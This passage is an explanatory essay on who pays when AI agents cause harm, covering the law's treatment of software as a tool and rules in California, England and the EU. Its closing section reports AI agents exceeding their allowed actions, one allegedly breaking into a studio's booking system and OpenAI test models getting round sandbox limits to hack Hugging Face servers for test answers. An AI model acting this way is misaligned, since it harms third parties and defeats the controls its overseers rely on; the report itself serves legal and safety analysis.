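# Liability for harm by AI agents: the tool label and measured autonomy

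## What does it mean for the law to treat an AI agent as a tool?

An AI agent is an AI system that works towards a goal over several steps, using software and online services, and chooses at least some of those steps itself. Businesses use agents to write code, buy goods, handle refunds and answer customers, often with nobody watching each step. When an agent harms someone, a court has to find a person or a company to pay, because a program owns nothing and nobody can sue it. Much of the law starts from the tool label, the old idea that software is an instrument and what it does is the act of whoever uses it. The alternative is to make liability, the legal duty to compensate for a loss, depend on the agent's autonomy, meaning how far it acts without a human choosing, approving or watching its steps.

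Several parties are involved in an agent's work. A developer builds the model or the agent software, and different firms may build each. A deployer puts the agent to use and sets its permissions. A user gives it the task and is often also the deployer.

*Operational Agency* (Mukherjee and Chang, 2026) describes a user who asks an agent for a comprehensive report on market trends. The request is lawful and quite general, but to fulfil it the agent designs and launches several subordinate agents, which copy large amounts of copyrighted material from owners who have never heard of the user. This raises the question of who should pay the owners.

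Mukherjee and Chang fear that nobody will be held liable for the agents' copying. The user copied nothing personally, knew of no copying and could not supervise the agents' steps, while the developer can reply that its product has many lawful uses. But a judge who applied the tool label literally could easily hold the user liable, because the copying would be the user's own act, as if the user had used a photocopier. The outcome depends largely on how much weight a court gives to the agents' independence.

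### How the law assigns a loss

A loss stays with the person who suffers it unless a legal rule shifts it to someone else. The most common such rule is negligence, under which a person pays for harm that reasonable care would have prevented. A shop is negligent if it lets an agent send customers' records to anyone who asks, when any sensible manager would have blocked that. The victim has to prove the carelessness, and courts in many places are reluctant to award damages in negligence for purely financial loss, which software agents can easily cause.

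Under strict liability, a person can be liable for harm without having been careless. A contractor who demolishes a building with explosives must pay for the neighbour's cracked wall even if the crew took every precaution. Courts and legislatures apply this rule only to a fairly short list of activities.

Under product liability, a producer pays for harm caused by a defect in its product, such as a kitchen fire started by a toaster's faulty switch. Lawyers distinguish manufacturing defects, where one item departs from its design, from design defects, where the design itself is unreasonably dangerous. In *Liability for AI Agents*, Herbosch (2025) finds that this division fits AI poorly and proposes that courts count inadequate training data as a manufacturing defect.

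Vicarious liability makes one person pay for another person's wrong. A courier company pays when its driver carelessly hits a cyclist on a delivery round, even if it chose and trained the driver well. The company would usually not be liable if the driver had taken the van on a private trip, which lawyers call a frolic.

Foreseeability and causation limit liability under these rules. In negligence, a defendant pays only for harm of a kind a reasonable person could have expected. A landlord who ignores a loose stair rail should expect a fall, but not that the noise of the fall will make a horse bolt in the next street. Causation requires that the defendant's conduct made a difference, so a driver with a broken tail light does not pay for a head-on collision that would have happened anyway. Many scholars think AI makes causation unworkable. Herbosch disagrees and points to medical malpractice,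 where courts already decide cases even when nobody can be sure how a treatment affected the patient's recovery.

Comparative fault then divides the loss according to each party's share of the blame. If a speeding driver hits a cyclist who has no lights, and the jury puts 30 percent of the blame on the cyclist, the cyclist recovers $70,000 of a $100,000 loss.

When an AI agent acts independently, some of the steps between the last human decision and the harm are ones that no human chose. This makes it harder for the victim to show that anyone could have foreseen the harm or that anyone's carelessness caused it. Vicarious liability does not help, because it requires a second legal person who has done wrong, and a tool is not a legal person. How a court classifies the agent therefore affects which claims the victim can bring.

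### Where the tool label comes from

The clearest statement of the tool label in American statute law is in the National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws' *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (1999), a model act for state legislatures. According to Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*, a law firm's guide, every state except New York has adopted it, as has the District of Columbia. It was written to let electronic records and signatures serve in place of paper ones, and it does not change the substance of contract law.

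The commissioners had to deal with programs that place and accept orders on their own. They called such a program an "electronic agent" and defined it as an automated means that a person uses to start an action, or to respond to one, without an individual's review. In the official comments, explanatory notes that courts consult, they described it as a machine and a tool. They reasoned that whoever employs a tool is responsible for its results because the tool has "no independent volition of its own". A purchase order that a computer issues by itself when stock runs low therefore counts as the owner's, just as if an employee had typed it. Two such programs can form a contract with each other without either owner knowing. Contract law normally requires human intention, and the commissioners found it in the programming and use of the machines.

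The Act's drafters had in mind a program that can act only within its preset instructions, but they thought it conceivable that, within the Act's useful life, programs would gain "the ability to act autonomously, and not just automatically". They were thinking of computers that learn from experience and rewrite their own instructions. If that happens, they wrote, courts may construe the definition of an electronic agent accordingly.

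The definition does not require a program to follow fixed rules, so the natural reading is that an autonomous program still counts as an electronic agent and still binds its user. The commissioners did not suggest in that remark that the user would owe less, but they did concede that their reason for the rule, that a tool has no volition and works within preset limits, might stop being true of the machines.

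The Act governs only transactions, which the commissioners defined as dealings between people in business, commerce or government, excluding unilateral acts. The Future of Privacy Forum's *From Chatbot to Checkout* accordingly applies it to AI shopping agents. The Act does not cover the copyright owners in Mukherjee and Chang's case, because they never dealt with the user, but they can borrow the commissioners' reasoning.

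The tool label also has a source in agency law, the body of rules on acting for someone else. The American Law Institute's *Restatement of the Law, Third, Agency* (2006) summarizes judge-made law and often guides courts, though it does not bind them. Comment e to section 1.04, as Powell quotes it in *Autonomous Systems as Legal Agents*, classes programs as instrumentalities of the people who use them, alongside animals and inanimate objects. Under the comment, software can be neither an agent nor a principal, the person for whom an agent acts. Both must be persons, meaning they can hold rights and owe duties, and a program can do neither.

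Powell emphasises the words "at present" in the comment. He thinks the drafters left room for their classification to change and had only rule-following programs in mind, and he argues from this that courts should recognise autonomous systems as persons in agency law. The phrase does show that the drafters saw their classification as provisional, but the inference to personhood is Powell's own.

*Agency Law in Cyberspace*, by DeMott, the Restatement's chief drafter, gives the fullest account of what the tool classification means in practice. She puts an electronic agent in the same class as a typewriter, a calculator or a fax machine. If the agent malfunctions, even in a way that neither its designer nor its user anticipated, the consequences for the user under agency law are the same as for any other faulty instrument. She rejects the comparison with an employee on a frolic, so in her view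 a user cannot disown a program's actions because it behaved strangely.

In *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020), the Singapore Court of Appeal applied related reasoning to a trading program. Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange and was the main supplier of buy and sell orders on it. In April 2017 Quoine changed some passwords but failed to update the program that fetched prices from other exchanges, which cut the program off. As a result, the exchange's system forced two customers to close their positions at the best price on offer, which came from another trader, B2C2. B2C2's director, Maxime Boonen, had written a fallback price of 10 bitcoin for one ether into its software so that it would always have a price to use. Thirteen trades went through at roughly 250 times the market rate. Quoine reversed them the next day, and B2C2 sued for breach of contract.

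Quoine argued that the customers had been mistaken about the price, and that a contract cannot stand if the other side knew of such a mistake. No human on either side was present when the contracts were made, so the court had to decide whose knowledge counted. The majority chose the programmer's, because B2C2's software was deterministic: it always gave the same output for the same input, so the programmer had fixed that output. The majority were willing to consider what the programmer knew from the time of programming until the contract was made. The trial judge had found that Boonen, the programmer, did not set the price to exploit other people's errors, and the trades stood.

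Jonathan Mance dissented, writing that computers are "outworkers, not overlords". He thought the use of a computer was no reason for a court to ignore circumstances it would normally consider. He would have undone the trades because any reasonable trader who learned of them would have seen a fundamental error at once. Boonen had emailed Quoine the next morning about a "Major Quoine database breakdown".

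*Quoine* is limited authority for AI agents. The majority tied its approach to deterministic programs, and the trial judge expected the law to develop further where a computer "could therefore be said to have a mind of its own". Whether the court looked to the programmer or the user also mattered little in that case, because Boonen wrote the software and was a director of the company running it. When one firm trains a model and another deploys it, the two approaches lead to different defendants.

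All of this is contract and agency law, and most of it concerns parties who chose to deal through machines. Herbosch contrasts a driver who decides to use an automated car with a patient whose hospital uses AI without the patient's knowledge. The copyright owners are in the patient's position, so a court that applies the tool label to their case is reasoning by analogy.

### What the label assumes and what it achieves

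The tool label fits a hammer well because the carpenter chooses both the means and the end, can predict what a blow will do, and has to swing the hammer before anything happens. The label fits older software nearly as well. Herbosch gives the example of a vending machine, which dispenses a drink in response to a coin and a button press because someone specified that response. He contrasts it with a spam filter that forms its own rules from examples of good and bad email. An agent goes further than the filter because it also decides what to do next and then does it.

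The tool label's assumption that the user chooses the means is the one agents most plainly violate. In Mukherjee and Chang's case, the user asked for a report, and the agent chose to launch helpers and copy protected material.

Lawyers tend to treat predictability and determinism as the same thing. B2C2's program was deterministic, yet Boonen said he was surprised when he saw the trades. A language model with random sampling switched off will in principle give the same output for the same input, but nobody can tell in advance what it will do with a new task. Determinism in the Singapore court's sense is therefore a poor guide to whether a user could have expected the harm.

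The commissioners' 1999 definition covered programs that initiate actions, so the idea that software starts nothing itself was doubtful even then. They assumed that a human would switch the program on and that limits on it would hold afterwards. A human still switches on an agent with broad permissions, but the limits may be very loose.

Still, the tool label has advantages. It ensures that the victim always has a person or company to sue, and the court need not examine the software or decide how independent it was. It also rules out the defense that the computer did it, which California has since barred for AI in AB 316. The label can improve design too. Under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a person who makes a mistake while dealing with someone else's electronic agent can sometimes cancel the result if the program offered no chance to correct it. The commissioners noted that this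 gives businesses a reason to add a confirmation screen.

Treating an AI agent as a tool does not guarantee that the person its actions are attributed to will pay for the harm it causes. Once a court attributes an order to a buyer, the buyer owes the price. In a negligence claim for an injury, however, the victim must also show that the user was careless. Someone whose well-maintained fax machine catches fire, for example, is not automatically liable for the damage to the neighbours' house. Similarly, a deployer who chose a reputable agent, set sensible permissions and checked on it from time to time may have a good defence.

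### Tool, product and legal agent

Something can be both a tool and a product, though people often treat "tool", "product" and "agent" as competing labels. A carpenter who uses a hammer is responsible for where it lands, and the manufacturer is responsible if the head flies off. Similarly, calling an AI agent a tool means treating its conduct as the user's act, while calling it a product allows a claim against the developer if the agent was defective. A victim might reasonably pursue both the user and the developer.

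Under the Restatement, legal agency arises when one person agrees to act on another's behalf and under the other's control, and the other consents. Both have to be persons, and the agent owes the principal a duty of loyalty. A company's purchasing manager is a legal agent, but a program that does the same purchasing is not, although the industry calls it an agent, as the commissioners did. In *AI Agents and the Law* (2025), Riedl and Desai conclude that the computing idea of an agent matches only some of the legal ideas of agency. Economists also use the word for someone to whom another person delegates decisions, and *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems* (2025) extends the economic analysis to agents that run on language models.

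The tool label can hurt or help the user of an AI agent. In contract law, it is harsher on the user than legal agency would be. A principal can sometimes escape a deal by showing that a human agent had no authority to make it, but DeMott allows no comparable escape to the user of a faulty program. When someone is harmed, the label can favour the user instead. If a clerk carelessly deletes a client's files, the employer is liable however careful it was, because the clerk's fault is enough. If a program deletes them, perhaps no one is at fault, and the client has to show that the firm was careless or the software was defective. A firm that replaces clerks with AI agents may therefore avoid a liability it used to carry.

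Scholars disagree about how serious the resulting gap is. Mukherjee and Chang argue that the law of civil wrongs expects either a tool under someone's control or a person who can be held responsible, and that modern AI is neither. Herbosch thinks that AI largely resembles the products courts already know, and that targeted changes are enough. All three agree that the people behind these systems do not wholly fix their behaviour in advance, but they differ over whether this should change the rules.

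Roman law made a master less liable when a slave acted more independently. Mukherjee and Chang recall that a master was fully liable for a deal that a slave made on his direct orders. If the slave was managing a fund that the master had entrusted to him, the master was liable only up to the value of that fund. A modern rule could just as well do the opposite and demand more of a deployer who gives an agent more independence.

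The question is whether the legal result should vary with a measurement of the agent's autonomy. A regime that adjusts the duty of care, the share of the loss or the burden of proof in this way is called graduated liability. A measurement here means something the parties can put in evidence and dispute, such as a place on one of the ordered scales that researchers have proposed, and not merely a judge's impression that the software seemed independent. Autonomy is different from capability, which is what an agent can do when given the chance. An agent able to run a warehouse unaided has little autonomy if a manager approves every order. In the market report case, the question is whether the copyright owners' claims against the user, the deployer and the developer should depend on whether the logs show that the user approved every download or none.

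## Who pays under current law when an AI agent causes harm?

Apart from special rules for automated cars, courts still decide claims about AI agents under the general law of contract, negligence and defective products. Legislators and lawyers have begun to adapt that law. A California statute on AI defences took effect in January 2026, a British panel published a legal statement on AI harms in July, and a European Union directive extends product liability to software from 9 December. All three deal with autonomy in some way, but they give it different legal effects.

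Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* describes a small dispute of the kind these rules now have to settle. An Australian man asked his AI agent to get him a place in a full fitness class, and the agent allegedly broke into the studio's booking system and removed another customer to make room. His request for a place was not in itself a request to break in. The studio may want the cost of repairing its system, and the other customer has lost a class. They could pursue the user, the firm that supplied the agent or the developer of the underlying model, and each could blame the others.

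### California's ban on one defence

Section 1714.46 of the California Civil Code, added by AB 316, defines AI to include any machine-based system that "varies in its level of autonomy" and infers from its input how to produce outputs. This definition covers both a spam filter and an agent that works unattended for days, and the section applies the same rules to a system whatever its level of autonomy.

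Under subsection (b), a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" an AI that allegedly caused harm may not argue that the AI did so autonomously. If the fitness studio sued in California, neither the user nor the developer could use that defense.

The ban was preventive, since the California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis of the bill, *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025), found no defendant who had won with this argument. Its one example of an attempt was Canadian. In 2022 an Air Canada chatbot told Jake Moffatt that he could buy a full-fare ticket to his grandmother's funeral and claim the bereavement discount afterwards. The airline refused to pay because its policy required passengers to request the discount before the flight. It argued before British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal that Moffatt should have followed the chatbot's link to the correct policy. The tribunal also took the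 airline to be arguing that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions.

The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, rejected both arguments in February 2024 and ordered the airline to pay $812.02 in damages and fees. He found it made no difference whether the information came from "a static page or a chatbot". The claim was for negligent misrepresentation, so Moffatt still had to show that the airline had not taken enough care over what its chatbot told customers. The tribunal hears small claims, and its decisions do not bind other courts. The case also involved a chatbot that only gave information, whereas the Australian agent acted on someone else's system.

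Subsection (c) of the California statute lets defendants raise any other defence and present evidence on causation, foreseeability and the comparative fault of "any other person or entity". Two business groups, TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce, had opposed the bill because they feared courts would read it as excluding all evidence about how an AI system behaved. They had named the same three issues as being at stake. The plaintiff's burden of proof is unchanged, as even the bill's supporters acknowledged.

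The user in the fitness case could therefore argue that no reasonable person would expect a request for a class to end in a break-in. As evidence, he could show that the agent chose the method itself, gave no warning and asked for no approval. Subsection (b) bars him from using the agent's autonomy as a defense in itself, but subsection (c) lets him use this evidence of autonomy to show that the harm was unforeseeable.

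Abungu (2026) expects foreseeability to be a serious hurdle in negligence suits over agents, because their decision processes can make specific errors practically impossible to anticipate. Much depends on whether the judge accepts the plaintiff's general description of the risk or the defendant's description of the particular accident. The studio would argue that agents with internet access sometimes get round security to finish a task, while the user would argue that nobody could have predicted that this agent would find this flaw in this booking system. The user's defence should weaken as more such incidents become public, including the break-ins by agents under test in 2026.

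The reference to other persons and entities also matters when a jury divides the loss because, on a natural reading, the statute keeps the whole loss among people and companies. In California, each defendant who shares liability is answerable for all of the victim's economic loss, but pays only its own share of non-economic damages such as pain and suffering. If a jury could assign 40 percent of the blame to the agent itself, the victim would lose 40 percent of the non-economic damages, because nobody could collect that share from a program.

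### American law outside California

Most states have no equivalent of AB 316, so victims there rely on older law. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, told Axios that courts are unlikely to impose strict liability on AI makers if the courts regard AI as socially useful. Plaintiffs would then have to prove carelessness in testing, release, monitoring or safeguards, while the industry is still working out what reasonable care means. Calo thinks negligence law can still push companies towards better controls, as it has in computer security.

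An injured party may be able to prove carelessness without understanding the model. Anat Lior of Drexel University gave Axios the example of an automated car that runs a red light, where a court can infer fault from the event itself. A court might likewise infer fault when an agent breaks into a booking system, but it would still have to decide whether the developer was at fault for how it trained the model or the deployer for giving it unrestricted internet access. Lior thinks the leading AI laboratories are often best placed to bear primary responsibility, with a share for firms whose hosting or deployment choices contributed to the harm.

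A product defect claim sometimes does not require proof of carelessness, but the court must first accept that software is a product. Legal Theory Blog's *Duffourc on Liability for Product Behavior* (2026) reproduces the abstract of an article by Mindy Duffourc, who finds American courts divided. One state classified an online gambling app as a product, and another refused to classify the same app as one. Even where software qualifies, Duffourc argues, the tests for defects suit AI poorly. Courts traditionally look for a dangerous condition in a product, such as a cracked brake disc, while an AI system causes harm through its behaviour. The law sets standards of behaviour for people and companies but not for products. The studio would have to argue that the fault lay in how the agent was built, not just in what it did, and this is harder the more the agent's conduct depended on its task and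 the websites it encountered.

*Garcia v. Character Technologies* is the best-known case on whether a chatbot app is a product. Megan Garcia sued after the suicide of her fourteen-year-old son, who had spent months talking to chatbots on the Character.AI app. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let most of her claims go ahead and treated the app as a product for claims about its design, but not for claims about the ideas its characters expressed. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, before any court had decided whether the design was defective. The ruling is an early decision by one trial judge, and the classification did not depend on how autonomous the software was.

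In *Mobley v. Workday*, autonomy counted against the software vendor. Derek Mobley says that Workday's screening tools rejected him for more than a hundred jobs because of his race, age and disability. Workday replied that the employers made the decisions and that it only sold them software. In July 2024 a federal judge in California let the case proceed on the theory that Workday was the employers' legal agent, because they had allegedly given it the job of rejecting applicants. The judge distinguished tools that mechanically apply an employer's criteria from tools that take part in the decision, and declined to treat a decision by software differently from one by a human recruiter. In May 2025 she allowed applicants aged 40 and over to join the age claim as a group.

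The legal agent in *Mobley* is Workday, not its software, and no court has found that the company discriminated. Still, the judge's reasoning is hard to reconcile with calling the software a tool. If the employers had used a spreadsheet, a claim against its maker would have been dismissed, but the claim against Workday went ahead because its software allegedly did more of the deciding.

An AI agent's autonomy tends to help the defendant when the legal claim requires intent. Under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main American hacking statute, a victim can sue someone who intentionally accessed a computer without authorisation. When an agent breaks in on its own initiative, neither the user nor the developer may have intended it. Stan (2026), in *When a rogue AI agent hacks a company, who is liable?*, concluded that the law has no clear answer to this situation. The victim can still sue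 in negligence, but must then prove carelessness and sometimes also overcome courts' reluctance to compensate purely financial loss. Public authorities may act sooner than private plaintiffs. According to Axios, more than a dozen state attorneys general have asked OpenAI to preserve documents about an incident involving Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, in case they take action under consumer-protection, privacy or computer-crime laws.

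### Proposals in Congress

Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*, reported in October that the White House wanted to rely on lawsuits rather than new rules to keep AI safe. Experts doubted that existing American law covers rogue agents, and members of Congress were drafting bills. The White House's approach depends heavily on existing law, which courts have barely tested on agents.

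Two Senate bills from 2025 would shift liability in opposite directions. The AI LEAD Act, from Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley, would class AI systems as products under federal law and allow suits against developers for defective design and inadequate warnings. It would end the disagreement that Duffourc describes. Deployers would face the same liability if they substantially modified a system or deliberately misused it. The RISE Act, from Cynthia Lummis, would protect developers when professionals such as doctors and lawyers use their systems at work, provided the developers publish specified information about the model. This would leave professionals with more of the risk. Neither bill makes liability depend on how autonomous a system is. Each will lapse unless it passes before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027.

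Congress could also override state law. In July 2025 the U.S. Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year limit on state AI regulation from a budget bill. That December, President Trump signed an executive order that set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and called for legislation to displace them. The wording of any override would determine whether it displaced AB 316. If it spared only laws that apply to everyone, AB 316 would be vulnerable because it names AI, while California's ordinary negligence law would survive. Losing AB 316 might have only a modest practical effect. Defendants could again argue that the AI acted by itself, but the California Senate committee found nobody who had won with that argument before AB 316 banned it.

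### The British legal statement

The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce is an industry-led group under Sir Geoffrey Vos, the head of civil justice in England and Wales. Freshfields' *UKJT legal statement on liability for AI harms* (2026) dates the group's final statement to 7 July 2026. The statement is not binding, but Legal IT Insider's *AI liability clarified?* notes that English judges adopted the group's earlier statements on cryptoassets and smart contracts. The statement covers only unintentional harm and excludes intellectual property, data protection and contract formation.

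The Taskforce defines AI as "a technology that is autonomous". In *Who is liable if AI goes wrong?*, Whittaker, a lawyer at Burges Salmon who sat on the statement's expert group, explains that this refers to an unpredictable relation between input and output, opaque reasoning and a user's limited ability to control the output. The definition does not require freedom to act without human approval. A chatbot that answers one question and then waits meets it, although a person reads everything the chatbot writes before anything happens.

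The Taskforce starts from the premise that AI has no legal personality, so nobody can be vicariously liable for an AI system. A firm in England that replaces a careless clerk with an agent therefore escapes one form of liability. But an employer remains vicariously liable for an employee who misuses AI, and some duties of care cannot be passed to anyone else, such as a hospital's duty to keep its patients safe or an employer's duty to provide a safe system of work. Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026) explains that, on the final statement's analysis, whoever owes such a duty is likely to be liable for AI harm even if they were not careless in using the AI. A hospital whose diagnostic tool fails would compensate the patient, however autonomous it was, and then try to recover the money from the tool's developer.

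Elsewhere the main route is negligence. Pinsent Masons' *AI developer liability for harms linked to autonomy of their systems* quotes a passage according to which it is "highly likely" that a developer "and/or" deployer would be liable for harm from autonomous acts, "unless acts of the kind in question were unforeseeable". Much would depend on the system's capabilities and limitations, "the level of autonomy", and how far people supervised it or should have. The "and/or" leaves open which of the two pays. The phrase "of the kind" bears on Abungu's problem because it makes the test about the type of act. The fitness studio would only have to show that someone could have predicted that an agent might get round access controls to complete a task, not that anyone could have predicted this particular hack.

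The law firms read the passage differently. Pinsent Masons concludes that the more a system can do without human input, the more likely its developer is to be liable. The quoted passage is more cautious, listing autonomy as one of several relevant facts without specifying whether it makes liability more or less likely. A&O Shearman's *AI liability* reports from the same statement that courts may find it difficult to hold AI providers liable at higher levels of autonomy unless tort law, the law of civil wrongs, develops further.

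Both readings can be right, since autonomy affects different parts of a negligence claim. Someone who releases a highly autonomous system may have to supervise it more closely, which makes it easier for the claimant to prove a breach of the standard of care. But an agent that chooses a long series of steps for itself can also cause harm that nobody expected and that nobody can trace to a particular failure of care, which helps the defendant dispute foreseeability and causation.

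The Taskforce also had to decide whether an agent's own act should break the chain of causation. According to Freshfields, it drew a comparison with a knife manufacturer, who is not normally liable for a stabbing because the attacker's independent decision breaks the chain. The Taskforce treats criminal misuse of AI the same way, unless the system was obviously dangerous or the defendant could and should have prevented the misuse. An agent's autonomous act resembles a human decision more closely than an ordinary malfunction does. But if it broke the chain, the victim might have nobody to sue, because there is no attacker. The Taskforce considers liability highly likely, so autonomy would not be a complete defence.

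The developer of a general-purpose model is less exposed to liability than the developer of a specialised application. The Taskforce thinks the model's developer is unlikely to be liable for unforeseeable or insufficiently tested uses, because the model has so many possible uses. A&O Shearman calls application developers the "squeezed middle" because they may be liable to the victim without having a contract that lets them recover from the model's developer. In September, Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights objected in *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) that large developers have far too much freedom to pass liability on to deployers, who are often less able to identify risks or prevent harm. The committee wants responsibility to rest with those best able to prevent harm. Rossini (2026), in *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?*, likewise finds the most important gaps in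 the liability of model developers.

The victim's own conduct can reduce the damages. Mishcon de Reya repeats the statement's example of a driver who follows an AI-planned route knowing that it is dangerous and that a safer one exists. The Taskforce also mentions commercial users who ignore warnings or fail to step in when errors first appear. A firm that left its own agent unwatched may therefore recover less from the developer if the agent damages its business. A third party such as the fitness studio could not have watched the agent, so it would normally recover in full if its claim succeeded.

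Opaque systems also make it hard to prove what would have happened if the defendant had taken proper care. According to A&O Shearman, the Taskforce suggests that courts could treat a claimant's evidence more generously if the defendant failed to keep relevant records. This gives deployers a practical reason to log which steps their agents took and who approved them, since without logs they could have trouble proving that they supervised the agent at all. Simulations that compare different inputs or safeguards might also help show what would have happened with proper care. Where several careless parties each contributed to one harm, a claimant may need to show only that a party "materially contributed to the damage".

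Strict product liability has played little part in Britain so far. The Consumer Protection Act 1987 covers defective goods, and the Taskforce thinks it unlikely to apply to AI that is purely software. It would cover a warehouse robot that runs an AI model but probably not an agent that works through a browser. The Law Commission's *Product Liability Terms of Reference* (2025) list AI among the emerging technologies its review must consider, and its *Product liability* page says the public consultation ends on 14 January 2027. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), from Parliament's Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, lists "Liability and redress" as a gap in British protection against AI risks. Neither inquiry depends on the statement being wrong about what existing law allows.

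### The European directive

The European Union has the strictest rule for software makers. Producers there have been liable without fault for defective products since 1985, and the EU updated the rules in 2024, according to the European Commission's *Liability for defective products*. Directive 2024/2853 expressly counts software as a product, whether customers install it or use it online, and treats the provider of an AI system as its manufacturer. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to write the directive into national law, according to Arnold & Porter's *Is change on the horizon for the UK product liability regime?* It covers products that reach the market after that date, and the older rules still apply to earlier ones.

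A product is defective under the directive if it does not provide the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. A court must consider, among other circumstances, the effect of any ability to keep learning or acquire new features after release. The directive's preamble adds that a manufacturer who designs a product with the ability to develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for behaviour that causes harm. By contrast, a defendant in England may escape liability by showing that an agent's behaviour was unforeseeable.

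Manufacturers can usually escape liability for a defect that arose after the product left their hands. The directive removes this defence if the defect was caused by software, an update or a missing safety update that the manufacturer still controls, as the developer of an online agent typically does. A separate defence covers defects that nobody could have discovered given the scientific and technical knowledge of the time, though member states may exclude it for some products. Developers of agents will probably rely on this second defence. Courts will then have to decide whether general knowledge that agents sometimes behave dangerously is enough to defeat it, or whether it fails only if the particular defect was discoverable.

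The directive also makes defects easier to prove. Suppose that an agent, told to tidy a family's online storage, deletes the only copies of their photographs. Once the family present enough evidence to make the claim plausible, the court can order the developer to disclose relevant evidence it holds, such as the agent's logs. The court presumes a defect if the developer refuses, or if the family prove an obvious malfunction in normal use or a breach of mandatory safety rules meant to prevent that kind of damage. If the family still can't tell from the logs what went wrong, they can ask the court to presume the defect, the causal link or both. They must show that technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and that a defect or causal link is at least likely. The preamble gives having to explain the inner workings of an AI system as an example of such difficulty. The developer can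 rebut any of these presumptions with evidence.

A separate firm that built the model may be liable alongside the firm that built the agent, because a model can be a defective component. Neither firm can exclude its liability to the family by contract. This largely prevents the model's developer from passing the victim's loss down the supply chain, the practice the British committee complained about.

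However, only individuals can claim under the directive, and only for death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property not used exclusively for professional purposes, and the loss of data not used professionally. The fitness studio cannot claim because it is a business, and the customer who lost a place cannot because they suffered none of these harms. Copyright owners whose work an agent copied are not covered either. The directive also does not apply to a deployer who uses an agent carelessly, unless the deployer has modified the agent substantially enough to count as a manufacturer.

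Under the AI Liability Directive, which the European Commission proposed in 2022, courts would in certain cases have presumed a causal link between a defendant's fault and an AI system's output, and claimants could have obtained evidence about high-risk systems. The Commission announced in 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal, so claims based on a deployer's or user's carelessness remain under the national laws of the 27 member states.

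### Is an AI agent still a mere instrument in law?

The claim is true in that no court or legislature discussed here treats an AI agent as a person. *Moffatt* also fits the tool label closely, since the tribunal held the airline responsible for its chatbot's answers just as it would have for text on a web page.

The tool label also implies that the agent's acts are the user's acts, but outside contract law the rules mostly do not work that way. California bars one defense and leaves the plaintiff to prove the rest of the case. English negligence law requires a judge to consider what the developer and the deployer could have foreseen and how closely they should have supervised the system. The EU directive makes the developer liable and largely disregards the user. In *Mobley*, the vendor faced a claim because its software allegedly did more than a tool would. Some lawyers argue that courts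 still see only an instrument, which describes the law of electronic contracts better than the law of accidents.

Autonomy is already one of many facts that matter under current law, and its effect varies from rule to rule. California's definition and the British statement both mention a "level of autonomy", but neither provides a scale for it. Victims are in the weakest position when an agent causes them purely financial loss and its deployer took reasonable care. They cannot use the EU directive, a negligence claim may fail, and they have no claim for an intentional wrong if nobody intended the harm.

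| Rule | Who may have to pay | Effect of the agent's autonomy | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's AB 316 | Anyone who developed, modified or used the AI, if the plaintiff proves the rest of the case | No excuse in itself, but may help to show that the harm was unforeseeable | In force since January 2026 |
| Negligence in the United States and England | A careless developer, deployer or user | Against the defendant on supervision; for the defendant on foreseeability and causation | In force, with few decisions on AI |
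| Wrongs that require intention, such as hacking | Whoever intended the act | Usually for the defendant | In force; unclear for agents that break in unprompted |
| American product liability | The developer, where the court accepts that software is a product | No settled effect | Courts divided; *Garcia* settled in January 2026 |
| Agency under American discrimination law (*Mobley*) | A vendor that takes over an employer's decisions | Against the vendor | Early rulings only; no finding of discrimination |
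| English duties that cannot be passed on | Hospitals, employers and others who owe such a duty | None | The Taskforce's non-binding view of existing law |
| Britain's Consumer Protection Act 1987 | The producer of a physical product that contains AI | No direct effect | In force; Law Commission consultation open until 14 January 2027 |
| EU Directive 2024/2853 | The manufacturer of the software or of a defective component | Against the manufacturer, subject to a defence for undiscoverable defects | Covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026 |
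| EU AI Liability Directive | Careless providers and users of AI | Would have made a causal link easier to prove | Withdrawn |

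## What have tests and incidents shown agents doing?

The legal rules on foreseeability and supervision depend on how agents behave. Calling an agent a tool assumes that the user picks the means, the output is predictable and the software starts nothing by itself. Evidence against these assumptions comes mainly from tests and everyday use. Four large AI developers admitted in 2026 that their models had broken into other organisations' computers during tests, and journalists and victims have described agents that went wrong while working for ordinary people. The tests are better documented because the developers kept logs, but the developers chose which parts to publish.

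### Break-ins during testing

Before releasing a new model, developers test how well it can hack so that they know which safeguards it needs. In a common exercise called capture the flag, testers hide a piece of information on a computer and tell the model to break in and retrieve it. The target is fictional, and the test machines usually have no connection to the internet.

On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, disclosed that an AI agent had broken into its systems. Five days later OpenAI (2026) announced that its own models had done it. OpenAI had been testing GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research model, which it never intended to release, on ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit software flaws. OpenAI had asked for advanced hacking and had left off the filters that would normally block it. But the test machines had no direct internet access,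 and nobody had asked for an attack on Hugging Face. The models got online anyway and broke into Hugging Face to find the test's solutions.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) summarises the damage described in OpenAI's technical report. The agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, took full control of at least one machine and downloaded four private code repositories. They also got into the systems of a customer of Modal Labs, a cloud company, and read 956 stored secrets inside OpenAI. The Record reported that Hugging Face had found no sign of tampering with public models and datasets, but was still checking whether the intruders had reached customers' data.

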